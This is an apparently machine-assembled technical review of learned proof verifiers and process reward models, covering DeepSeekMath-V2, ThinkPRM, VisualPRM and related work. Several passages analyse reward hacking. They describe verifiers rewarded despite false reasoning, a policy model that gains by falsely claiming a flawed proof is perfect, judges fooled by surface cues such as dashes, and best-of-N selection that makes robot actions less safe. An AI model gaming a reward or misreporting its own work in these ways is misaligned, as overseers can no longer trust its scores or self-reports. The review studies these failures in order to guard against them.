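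Lean, a proof assistant, is a rule-based checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results. But it can only check proofs written in its formal language, and mathematicians mostly write in prose. In November 2025, DeepSeek released a system for prose proofs, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The system uses a generative reward model, the verifier, both to train the policy model and to guide it at test time.

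### Scoring the proof and scoring the analysis

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a published result without proving it cannot score 1. For the task above, a proof that factors n² + n into n(n + 1) and notes that one of two consecutive numbers must be even would score 1. A proof that only checks n from 1 to 10 and concludes that the claim is true would score 0.

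The verifier takes a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and ends with a score $s'$. If the expert score is $s$, its reward in GRPO training is

$$1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the analysis follows the required format.

This reward does not depend on the content of the analysis. The verifier could give the ten-case proof a 0, matching the expert score, on the false grounds that 3² + 3 is not 12, and still earn the full reward. To fix this, experts also scored a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The table applies both versions of the reward to the ten-case proof.

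| Analysis | Verifier's score | Reward from the score alone | Meta-verifier's score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases do not prove the claim for every n | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3² + 3 is not 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality was also used to reward the verifier in training, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing better analyses. A second round of expert grading would have been stronger evidence.

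Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found a cruder version of the loophole when they rewarded a verifier only for correctly judging proofs valid or invalid. A random verdict is right half the time, so training sometimes rewarded analyses full of repeated phrases and loops. Once such text became visible, the model often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps. The researchers added a language model that cancels the reward for malformed analyses but does not judge the mathematics.

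The meta-verifier catches invented faults but not missed ones, as the last row of the table shows. It is instructed to judge only the faults that an analysis reports, so an analysis that reports none passes even if the proof contains obvious errors. This does little harm during the verifier's training, because the expert score exposes missed faults, but it matters more once there are no expert scores.

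### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The policy model starts from the verifier's weights and learns to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. DeepSeek also wanted the model to find its own mistakes, but when asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore trained it to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format. Let $s$ now be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the policy model's own score, and $m$ the meta-verification score of the self-assessment. If the format is right, the reward is

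$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, m.$$

The next table compares honest self-assessments, which name the real faults, with dishonest ones, which claim a perfect proof.

| Proof's score | Self-assessment | Proof part | Self-assessment part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Honest, scores itself 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Dishonest, scores itself 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Honest, scores itself 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
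| 0.5 | Dishonest, scores itself 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Honest, scores itself 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

For a given proof, the model always gets a higher reward for being honest about its faults, but a better proof raises the reward further. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix the faults before finishing.

The incentive is weaker for small gaps. A false claim of perfection then loses only 0.12, because the meta-verifier does not penalize a self-assessment that reports no faults. Suppose that a proof is complete with probability $p$ and otherwise deserves 0.5. Claiming perfection earns on average $0.5 + 0.5p$ of the self-assessment part of the reward. Naming a gap earns at most $1 - p$ on average, because any gap named in a complete proof is imaginary. Claiming perfection therefore earns more whenever $p$ is above one third. A policy model trained on this reward should report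 fatal errors more readily than minor ones.

### Labels without human graders

As the policy model improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new training examples that contain them. Expert grading also becomes slower. The researchers first gave the graders several machine-written analyses of each proof, then noticed that the graders were mostly doing the meta-verifier's job, which is to check whether reported faults are real. This is easier than finding faults from scratch. They automated the whole procedure:

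1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier makes $m$ separate checks, and the analysis counts as confirmed if most of them support it.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

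Suppose $k = 1$ and, of eight analyses of a proof, six find no fault, one gives a score of 0.5 and one gives 0. If the meta-verifier confirms the analysis that gave 0, the proof gets a 0. If it confirms neither of the analyses that found fault, the proof gets a 1.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report that it agreed well with experts in quality checks. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler method, which keeps a label only if five judgements from three language models are unanimous. They had people check a sample from each of 30 groups of proofs and discarded 12 groups whose labels were too unreliable. In the other 18, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average, and the process took less than a twelfth of the work of full manual grading.

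If every analysis misses an error in a proof, both methods label the proof as correct, and training then teaches the verifier to accept the error.

### A search with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each

The final policy model can both write and verify proofs, so the test-time search uses it for everything. For each problem the search proceeds as follows:

1. Write 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one.
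2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. Pair each of them with 8 of its analyses, favouring those that report faults.
4. Write a revised proof from each pair and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 analyses.

Each round of the search adds 512 revised proofs. If each of these also gets 64 analyses, a full search of 16 rounds produces roughly 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses for a single problem, and nearly all the computation goes into verification.

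Passing all 64 analyses is a demanding test. If the analyses were independent, an error that each had only a 5% chance of finding would escape all 64 with a probability of 3.8%. Invented faults matter so much partly because the same strictness hurts correct proofs. Under the same assumption, if each analysis wrongly faulted a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

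The results come from two kinds of grader:

| Evaluation | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | 5 solved, 83.3% of points | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | 4 solved and part of another, 73.8% of points | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, 12 undergraduate problems | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half | Experts |
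| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Scores rise with up to seven revisions | Its own verifier |

The expert-graded results are much better evidence than the verifier-graded ones. DeepSeek trained its policy model to satisfy this verifier, so using the verifier to compare that model with GPT-5 and Gemini favours DeepSeek. If the policy model learned to write flawed proofs that the verifier accepts, those proofs would also count as successes. But on ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts graded only DeepSeek's model and took the other scores from the benchmark's authors. The two 2024 contests had also been public for months, so the model may have seen their problems in training.

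The best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The IMO result matched that of Seed-Prover, which wrote its proofs in Lean. These were leading results for 2025, but AI can now prove more than contest problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October on an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers.

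### What writing before scoring adds

DeepSeekMath-V2 does not show how much the written analysis contributes, because the researchers did not train a version that outputs only a number. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, compared verifiers with and without written analysis for scoring individual steps. They had a reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on these checks to create ThinkPRM. This took about 8,000 step labels, while a discriminative PRM built from the same model used all 712,000.

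ThinkPRM was better at finding errors on ProcessBench, by up to 8 points of F1. It also transferred better to other subjects, although both models had trained only on mathematics. When they selected among sampled answers, ThinkPRM led by 8 points on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems (about nine problems).

The training checks had to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues required only that a check's last verdict match whether the final answer was correct. This gave them 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the PRM trained on them was clearly worse. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses the same problem during reinforcement learning.

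*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained models on identical data either to reason before choosing the better of two whole responses or to choose immediately. At 32 billion parameters, the model that reasoned first was more accurate on reasoning tasks (98.3% versus 90.9%) but less accurate on difficult chat comparisons (81.1% versus 85.1%). Written analysis seems to help most when judging the responses requires working something out.

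ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, a problem GenPRM also had in tree search. Once ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. Each check typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while a discriminative PRM generates none.

### More solutions or more checks

The computation spent on checks could instead produce more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at matched compute. If each solution gets $V$ checks, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions take

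$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

units of compute, where one unit is one unchecked solution. With 32 checks of twice the solution's length, a single checked solution uses as much compute as 65 solutions for majority voting.

The table's middle column shows how much more compute best-of-N with a generative reward model needed to match majority voting's best result. The last column shows the improvement best-of-N eventually reached and the extra compute this took.

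| Model and problems | Compute to match voting | Eventual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double, at 256 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

At small budgets, generating more solutions works better than checking them. Checks start to help only once majority voting stops improving, at around 128 solutions. They help most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. The MATH results use only 128 problems, so each small improvement there amounts to a few more problems solved.

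When a developer uses checks, the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution should both grow with compute, but the number of solutions should grow faster. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions rises as $C^{0.57}$, where $C$ is the compute budget, and the best number of checks per solution rises as $C^{0.39}$. With 100 times the compute, a developer would generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about 6 times as many checks on each.

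Proofs have no final answers to vote on, so using so much compute on verification is easier for DeepSeek to justify than it would be for AIME problems. However, the researchers did not test whether 64 analyses per proof was a good number.

### Judging ability gained from solving problems

A model may not need training as a judge. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two reasoning models to find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7, compared with 78.3 for the best trained PRM in the test, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for final answers alone, its ability to find errors improved along with its problem-solving accuracy, and often improved first.

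The models may partly be solving each problem themselves and comparing the results. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no such training, raised its F1 from 45.1 to 63.9 when given its own solution as a reference. Doing the same for QwQ-32B did not help, perhaps because it already solves the problem when judging. A judge that relies on solving the problem will fail on problems it cannot solve. On one competition problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its own 64 solutions, of which 2 were correct. This fits DeepSeek's experience that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs.

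Training on proof labels may also teach a model to notice signs of a careless proof, such as missing justifications, without making it better at the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect this happened when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts. On a separate set of contest proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. On problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the margin of error.

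A judge can do surprisingly well using only surface features. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts any other proof only if it contains a line of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time on one test set, ahead of GPT-4.1. The rule worked because language models tend to fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote many of the valid proofs, often separate sections with dashes. A policy model trained against a judge that relied on such features would learn to write dashes.

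### Eight checks that must all accept

In July, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory published *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, which tests written verifiers. It contains 245 proof problems at undergraduate and doctoral level, along with 888 machine-written proofs that experts had judged. They asked eleven models to judge these proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Many of the correct verdicts came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

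On 31 of the doctoral problems, the researchers could compare how well each model proved theorems with how well it judged proofs. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), and the overall correlation between proving and judging was weak (0.21). GPT-5.5, for example, often rejected valid proofs for conventional omissions or harmless notation. Learning to solve problems thus seems to help a model find faults in a proof, but not judge which ones make it invalid.

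Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B to grade new proofs, adding one component at a time. They tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training. The last column shows the F1 score, which combines the two accuracies.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
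| Rewarded for the analysis too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

The third row independently supports DeepSeek's idea. Rewarding the quality of the analysis also improved the verdicts, whereas DeepSeek found no change in the accuracy of its scores. The meta-verifier here had a much easier task because it could compare each analysis with an expert's. The largest gain came from balancing the data. Experts had mostly labelled difficult proofs that contained errors, which trained the verifier to reject too many proofs. The researchers therefore had models repair flawed proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples.

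The final version accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it. If the checks were independent, only 19% of valid proofs would pass ($0.814^8$), and almost no invalid ones. In practice, requiring all eight lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by only two points and raised the share of invalid proofs rejected by eight. The checks evidently agree most of the time, including when they are wrong. The rule therefore rejects fewer valid proofs than it would with independent checks, but it also catches fewer invalid ones. The same probably applies to DeepSeek's 64 analyses, which all come from one model.

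Intern-S2 is a weak prover, scoring 27.0% on the undergraduate problems compared with 64.5% for GPT-5.5. But training made it a better judge than GPT-5.5, at least on this small test. The training data included other proofs of the benchmark problems, so the advantage may shrink on unfamiliar problems.

### Learned verifiers and the proofs of 2026

People and formal checkers confirmed the most famous mathematical results of 2026. Human experts have worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released it as about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library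 endorsed it the next day.

The correctness of that proof does not depend on learned verifiers, whatever part they played in finding it. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) calls Lean a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Repeated checks by one model may all miss the same plausible gap, whereas a proof assistant rejects it. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Before there is a formal proof, a learned verifier can read prose drafts and help a search choose which of several incomplete arguments to pursue.

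## VisualPRM: scoring reasoning about images and video

A verifier can check a written proof from the text alone, but when a problem includes a chart or diagram, it needs the picture to check the steps that describe it. Suppose a bar chart shows that a bakery sold 40 rolls on Monday, 55 on Tuesday and 35 on Wednesday, and the question asks how many more it sold on Tuesday than on Wednesday. The answer is 20. The scores below are invented.

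| Solution | Mistake | PRM without the chart | PRM with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 55, Wednesday 35; 55 − 35 = 20 | none | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Tuesday 50, Wednesday 35; 50 − 35 = 15 | misreads a bar | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| Tuesday 55, Wednesday 35; 55 + 35 = 90 | adds instead of subtracting | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |

Without the chart, the PRM catches the wrong operation but cannot tell the first two solutions apart.

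In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) removed the image from the input to a PRM built on a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Its score for judging steps fell from 67.5 to 54.9 when it had only a list of facts extracted from the image, and to 48.2 without the list, below the 50 expected from random guessing. This PRM was trained with images, so one trained only on text might do better, since it would still catch bad logic.

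A scorer that can see the image may still use it poorly. In *ViLBench*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had seven vision-language models score GPT-4o's solutions step by step, then picked the highest-scoring ones. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, this raised accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on problems that depend mainly on the text, but lowered it from 51.0% to 48.9% on problems that depend mainly on the diagram. Scoring whole solutions gave almost the same results.

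### Labels from 16 continuations per step

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM for such problems. They labelled steps by Monte Carlo sampling, as in Math-Shepherd. Models from the open InternVL2.5 family wrote four solutions to each question, and the researchers divided each solution into at most 12 steps. They then sampled 16 continuations from every step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the known answer. The dataset, VisualPRM400K, has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, on subjects including charts, geometry, science and scanned documents.

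This rule labels some wrong steps correct, as it does in text problems. The model can also reread the image when it continues a solution, so one continuation that reads the Tuesday bar as 55 is enough to label the earlier misreading correct. Only about 10% of the steps in the dataset are labeled wrong.

When the researchers used a stricter rule, labelling a step correct only if more than a quarter of its continuations succeeded, the PRM became slightly worse at both choosing answers and finding errors. This may be because stricter rules label some harmless steps as wrong. In one example from the dataset, the task is to find the date in a scanned letter, and the first step is only a plan for finding it. Just one of the 16 continuations succeeded, so even a slightly stricter rule would have labelled this step as wrong.

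VisualPRM reads the image, the question and the steps in order, and predicts a plus or minus sign after each step. The score of a solution is the average probability of a plus:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(+ \mid \text{image}, p, \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_i).$$

VisualPRM scores all the steps of a solution in a single pass. In best-of-8 selection with InternVL2.5-8B, ranking solutions by their average step score gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the lowest step score and 35.9% for the highest. The highest score doesn't separate good solutions from bad ones well because most solutions have an early step that scores close to 1.

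Another version, trained to predict whether each step raised or lowered the chance of success, reached only 37.4%, probably because of noise. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.18. Many of the apparent changes from one step to the next are therefore due to chance.

### How much VisualPRM improved answers

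Wang and colleagues tested best-of-8 selection on seven benchmarks: MMMU (college-level questions in many subjects), LogicVista (logic puzzles), and five sets of visual mathematics problems (MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse, DynaMath and WeMath). The table shows average accuracy.

| Policy model | Single attempt | Best-of-8 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 |
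| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 45.1% | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.2% | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 45.8% | 8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.7% | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 51.9% | 5.9 |

The gains varied widely between benchmarks. The largest model improved by 12.1 points on DynaMath but only 0.7 on MMMU. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the least overall. This may be because all the training solutions came from InternVL models, although MiniCPM gained nearly as much as the InternVL model of the same size.

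Much of the improvement comes from sampling more solutions, which also helps majority voting. The next table compares three selectors for InternVL2.5-8B. The ORM was trained on nearly the same data as VisualPRM, but with one label per solution.

| Selector | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38.8% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| ORM | 39.7% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| VisualPRM | 41.2% | 42.7% | 44.0% |

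With eight samples, majority voting alone provides 6.0 of the 8.4 points. VisualPRM's advantage is clearer with more samples, because its accuracy keeps rising after the ORM and majority voting level off. VisualPRM also led with 128 samples from MiniCPM-V2.6, at 40.4%, compared with 38.2% for the ORM and 35.5% for majority voting.

General vision-language models were much worse at choosing solutions. InternVL2.5-8B reached 33.2% when it judged its own solutions, compared with 33.0% for a random choice, and the 78-billion-parameter version raised this only to 34.2%. These models rated most steps as correct, so their scores hardly differed between solutions.

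### VisualProcessBench: labels from people

To test error detection directly, Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench, for which people labeled 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They marked 7,691 steps as wrong. ProcessBench asks a scorer to find only the first wrong step, but VisualProcessBench requires finding all of them, because newer models sometimes correct themselves and continue with sound reasoning.

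Thirteen people checked the steps in three days, or about 690 steps per person per day. In an eight-hour day, each person had roughly 40 seconds to compare a step with the image. The researchers reviewed about a tenth of the solutions and sent back batches with mistakes, but some subtle misreadings probably remain.

The benchmark's main measure, macro F1, averages two F1 scores, one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying wrong steps. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on wrong ones, for an average of 48.0. VisualPRM averaged 62.0, close to Gemini 2.0 Flash (62.3) and ahead of GPT-4o (60.3).

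Later PRMs have scored higher. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to reason before judging. It scored 69.2 using about 45,000 training examples instead of 400,000. They also report best-of-N gains of 22 to 23 points on three InternVL2.5 models, compared with 6 to 9 for VisualPRM. These gains need to be tested independently because they are so much larger than those of other PRMs.

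Small differences on the benchmark mean little because the test procedure affects the result. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested VisualPRM under its own procedure and reported a score of 55.9 instead of 62.0.

### Checking what a step claims to see

Kuang and colleagues also examined 57 steps that VisualPRM had misjudged. It accepted a misreading of the image in 20 of them and missed a mistake in subject knowledge in 8. In another 19, it gave a low score to a harmless first step, such as restating the question. The researchers attribute these low scores to the Monte Carlo labels, because even a sound first step rarely leads to the right answer on a hard problem.

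A scorer that has just read "the graph is a parabola" tends to accept the claim. Kuang and colleagues therefore trained TIM-PRM to ask a separate image-reading tool an open question, such as "What is the shape of the graph?", and compare the answer with the step it is scoring. On VisualProcessBench, the version with 8 billion parameters scored 61.7, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 61.1 without this training. The benefit was much larger at 2 billion parameters, where TIM-PRM scored 60.3 and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 51.1.

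Asking a question at every step is slow, so *Grounding the Score* describes a method that reads the image only once. The policy model states which visual fact each step relies on, and a separate model lists the facts it finds in the image. A matching function then gives each claim a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1, and the method combines the $M$ scores into a reliability

$$r = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j\Big)^{1/M}.$$

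If the claims "Tuesday 50" and "Wednesday 35" have support of 0.05 and 0.95, $r$ is 0.22, so one bad reading makes the whole solution unreliable. The method then takes the score of each step that depends on the image, a number from −1 to 1, and multiplies it by a factor that is near 0 when $r$ is low and near 1 when $r$ is high. With a factor of 0.06, a score of 0.9 for the step that misreads the bar becomes 0.05, while the score for the subtraction, which doesn't depend on the image, stays the same.

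This treats a misreading as uncertain instead of wrong. If the PRM had already correctly scored the step −0.9, the same factor would raise the score to −0.05. The check also misses any step that the policy model doesn't declare as dependent on the image.

The PRM trained for this method scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 62.1 without the extracted facts. The method's benefit on this benchmark must come from showing the PRM those facts, because multiplying a score by a positive factor cannot change its sign, and the benchmark counts only whether a step scores above or below zero.

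In best-of-8 selection over six benchmarks, it beat VisualPRM by an average of 1.3, 1.0 and 4.2 points with the 8-, 26- and 38-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 models. With the two smaller models, however, it scored more than 6 points lower on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole question inside the image, where checking visual facts should matter most.

### What uncertainty adds

A PRM that predicts step values can be wrong in two ways, as Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. Let $\pi_1$ be the model that wrote the continuations for the training labels, and $\pi_2$ the policy model in use. If the PRM predicts $r$ for a partial solution with values $q^{\pi_1}$ and $q^{\pi_2}$ under the two models, its error is

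$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}).$$

The first part of the error comes from imperfect training and the second from the difference between the models. Suppose the PRM predicts 0.85 for a half-finished solution that $\pi_1$ completes correctly 80% of the time and $\pi_2$ only 50%. The total error for $\pi_2$ is 0.35, of which 0.30 comes from using a weaker policy model.

BayesianPRM has 20 small scoring heads on one shared vision-language model. Another small network, trained on held-out data, gives more weight to the heads that seem most reliable for the solution being scored. The method then multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$, where $r_m$ is the head's prediction, so low predictions count more.

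If three heads with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their weighted average is 0.81 and the adjusted average is 0.61. If they predict 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, the adjustment lowers the average by only about 0.001. The method therefore penalises solutions on which the heads disagree, but it does much less to correct an overestimate that all the heads share, which is likely when they have all learned from a stronger model's continuations.

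The table shows average accuracy on MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and MMStar, a general set of questions about images. Each selector chose from 16 samples per question.

| Selector | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.79% | 49.39% |
| Majority voting | 54.32% | 52.19% |
| Standard PRM | 54.96% | 52.24% |
| BayesianPRM | 56.50% | 53.05% |

With Qwen3-VL-8B, BayesianPRM scored 0.81 points higher than the standard PRM, which had hardly improved on voting. The gain is small but probably real, since BayesianPRM scored higher on all four benchmarks. With InternVL3-8B, the gain was 1.54 points. Averaging the 20 heads equally gave 55.35%, so most of that gain came from weighting the heads differently.

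The predicted success rates improved more than the choices of solutions did. With InternVL3-8B, the mean squared error of the predictions fell by 17%. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of solutions, so lowering every score by the same amount would make the predictions more accurate without changing which solution is chosen.

Accurate values matter more when a developer uses them to decide how many samples to draw. A problem with a success rate of 0.5 needs 5 samples for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution, and one with a rate of 0.2 needs 14. If the PRM predicts 0.5 when the true rate is 0.2, the developer draws only 5 samples, and the chance falls to 67%.

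### Training on images and video

Reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards seems to improve reasoning more than perception. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO greatly reduced reasoning errors but barely changed the number of perception errors. The paper's method checks the policy model's perception first and does not train on the reasoning if the model fails that check.

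*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) gives perception a separate reward. The policy model writes down the visual facts, and a second model tries to answer the question from those facts without seeing the image. The perception reward is 1 if the second model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the bakery example, "Tuesday 50, Wednesday 35" would lead the second model to the wrong answer, 15, so the reward would be 0. The method suits charts better than mazes, which are hard to describe in words. A policy model might also learn to include the answer among the facts.

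In *ProcessThinker*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) rewarded the steps of reasoning about videos without training a reward model. They sampled four continuations after each step, used the share that reached the right answer as the step's score, and averaged the scores over up to six steps. A solution whose three steps scored 0.75, 0.75 and 0 would get 0.5, so good early steps earned some credit even if the final answer was wrong.

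The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to divide its reasoning into marked steps, then trained it with GRPO on 1,250 questions. The four benchmarks cover professional and educational videos (Video-MMMU), expert-level questions (MMVU), mathematics (VideoMathQA) and long videos (LongVideoBench).

| Training | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
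| None | 62.89% | 65.60% | 25.20% | 71.50% | 56.30% |
| Step format only | 58.78% | 64.48% | 23.57% | 68.50% | 53.83% |
| Final-answer reward | 60.78% | 67.36% | 27.86% | 74.20% | 57.55% |
| Mixed reward | 61.67% | 67.52% | 27.86% | 74.60% | 57.91% |
| Process reward | 63.33% | 68.48% | 31.67% | 75.40% | 59.72% |

The process reward did best on every benchmark, although on Video-MMMU it barely exceeded the untrained model. It still needs known answers and up to 96 continuations for every four solutions. Singh and colleagues found that a similar reward did worse than ordinary GRPO when both used the same number of tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation can offset the benefit of needing less data.

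### Choosing images and robot actions

Reward models can also score generated images by estimating how well an image matches a written request or how much people would like it. A developer can generate several images and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the score as the reward when training the generator. If the request is "a bakery window with three loaves", a reward model that miscounts the loaves would select images with the wrong number, and training on its scores could make the generator produce more of them.

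For robots, the candidates are short sequences of movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on 60 simulated tasks, such as placing a banana or handing over a soda can without touching obstacles or hands. At each decision, the policy model proposed up to 75 sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The researchers used this simulator instead of a learned reward model so that they could add known errors, such as 10 centimetres of noise in objects' predicted positions.

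Selection still helped on average. Across all the tasks and three kinds of error, choosing from 75 candidates instead of 1 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate simulator. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with errors and to 4.5% with an accurate simulator.

Some tasks went much worse with more candidates. In the soda task, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. In the banana task, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from only ten runs.

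Stronger evidence comes from a test that discarded every candidate the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe. The remaining candidate with the highest progress score was actually unsafe at 95 decisions when each decision started with 5 candidates, and at 161 when each started with 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions left out of the first count because none of the 5 candidates was predicted to be safe. A stricter safety rule based on the same predictions would not remove the unsafe top-scoring candidates, because the simulator predicts no violation for any of them.

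## What the cases share and where they differ

In several cases, a scorer gave high scores to a few bad outputs, and a procedure that favours high scores made those outputs more common. Beam search found repetitive solutions, medical answers grew longer and less accurate, and extra candidates made some robot tasks less safe. The cases differ in which scores have to be right and in how strongly the procedure favours outputs whose scores are wrong.

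### The four uses compared

| Use | What the scores must get right | Pressure on errors | How failure shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
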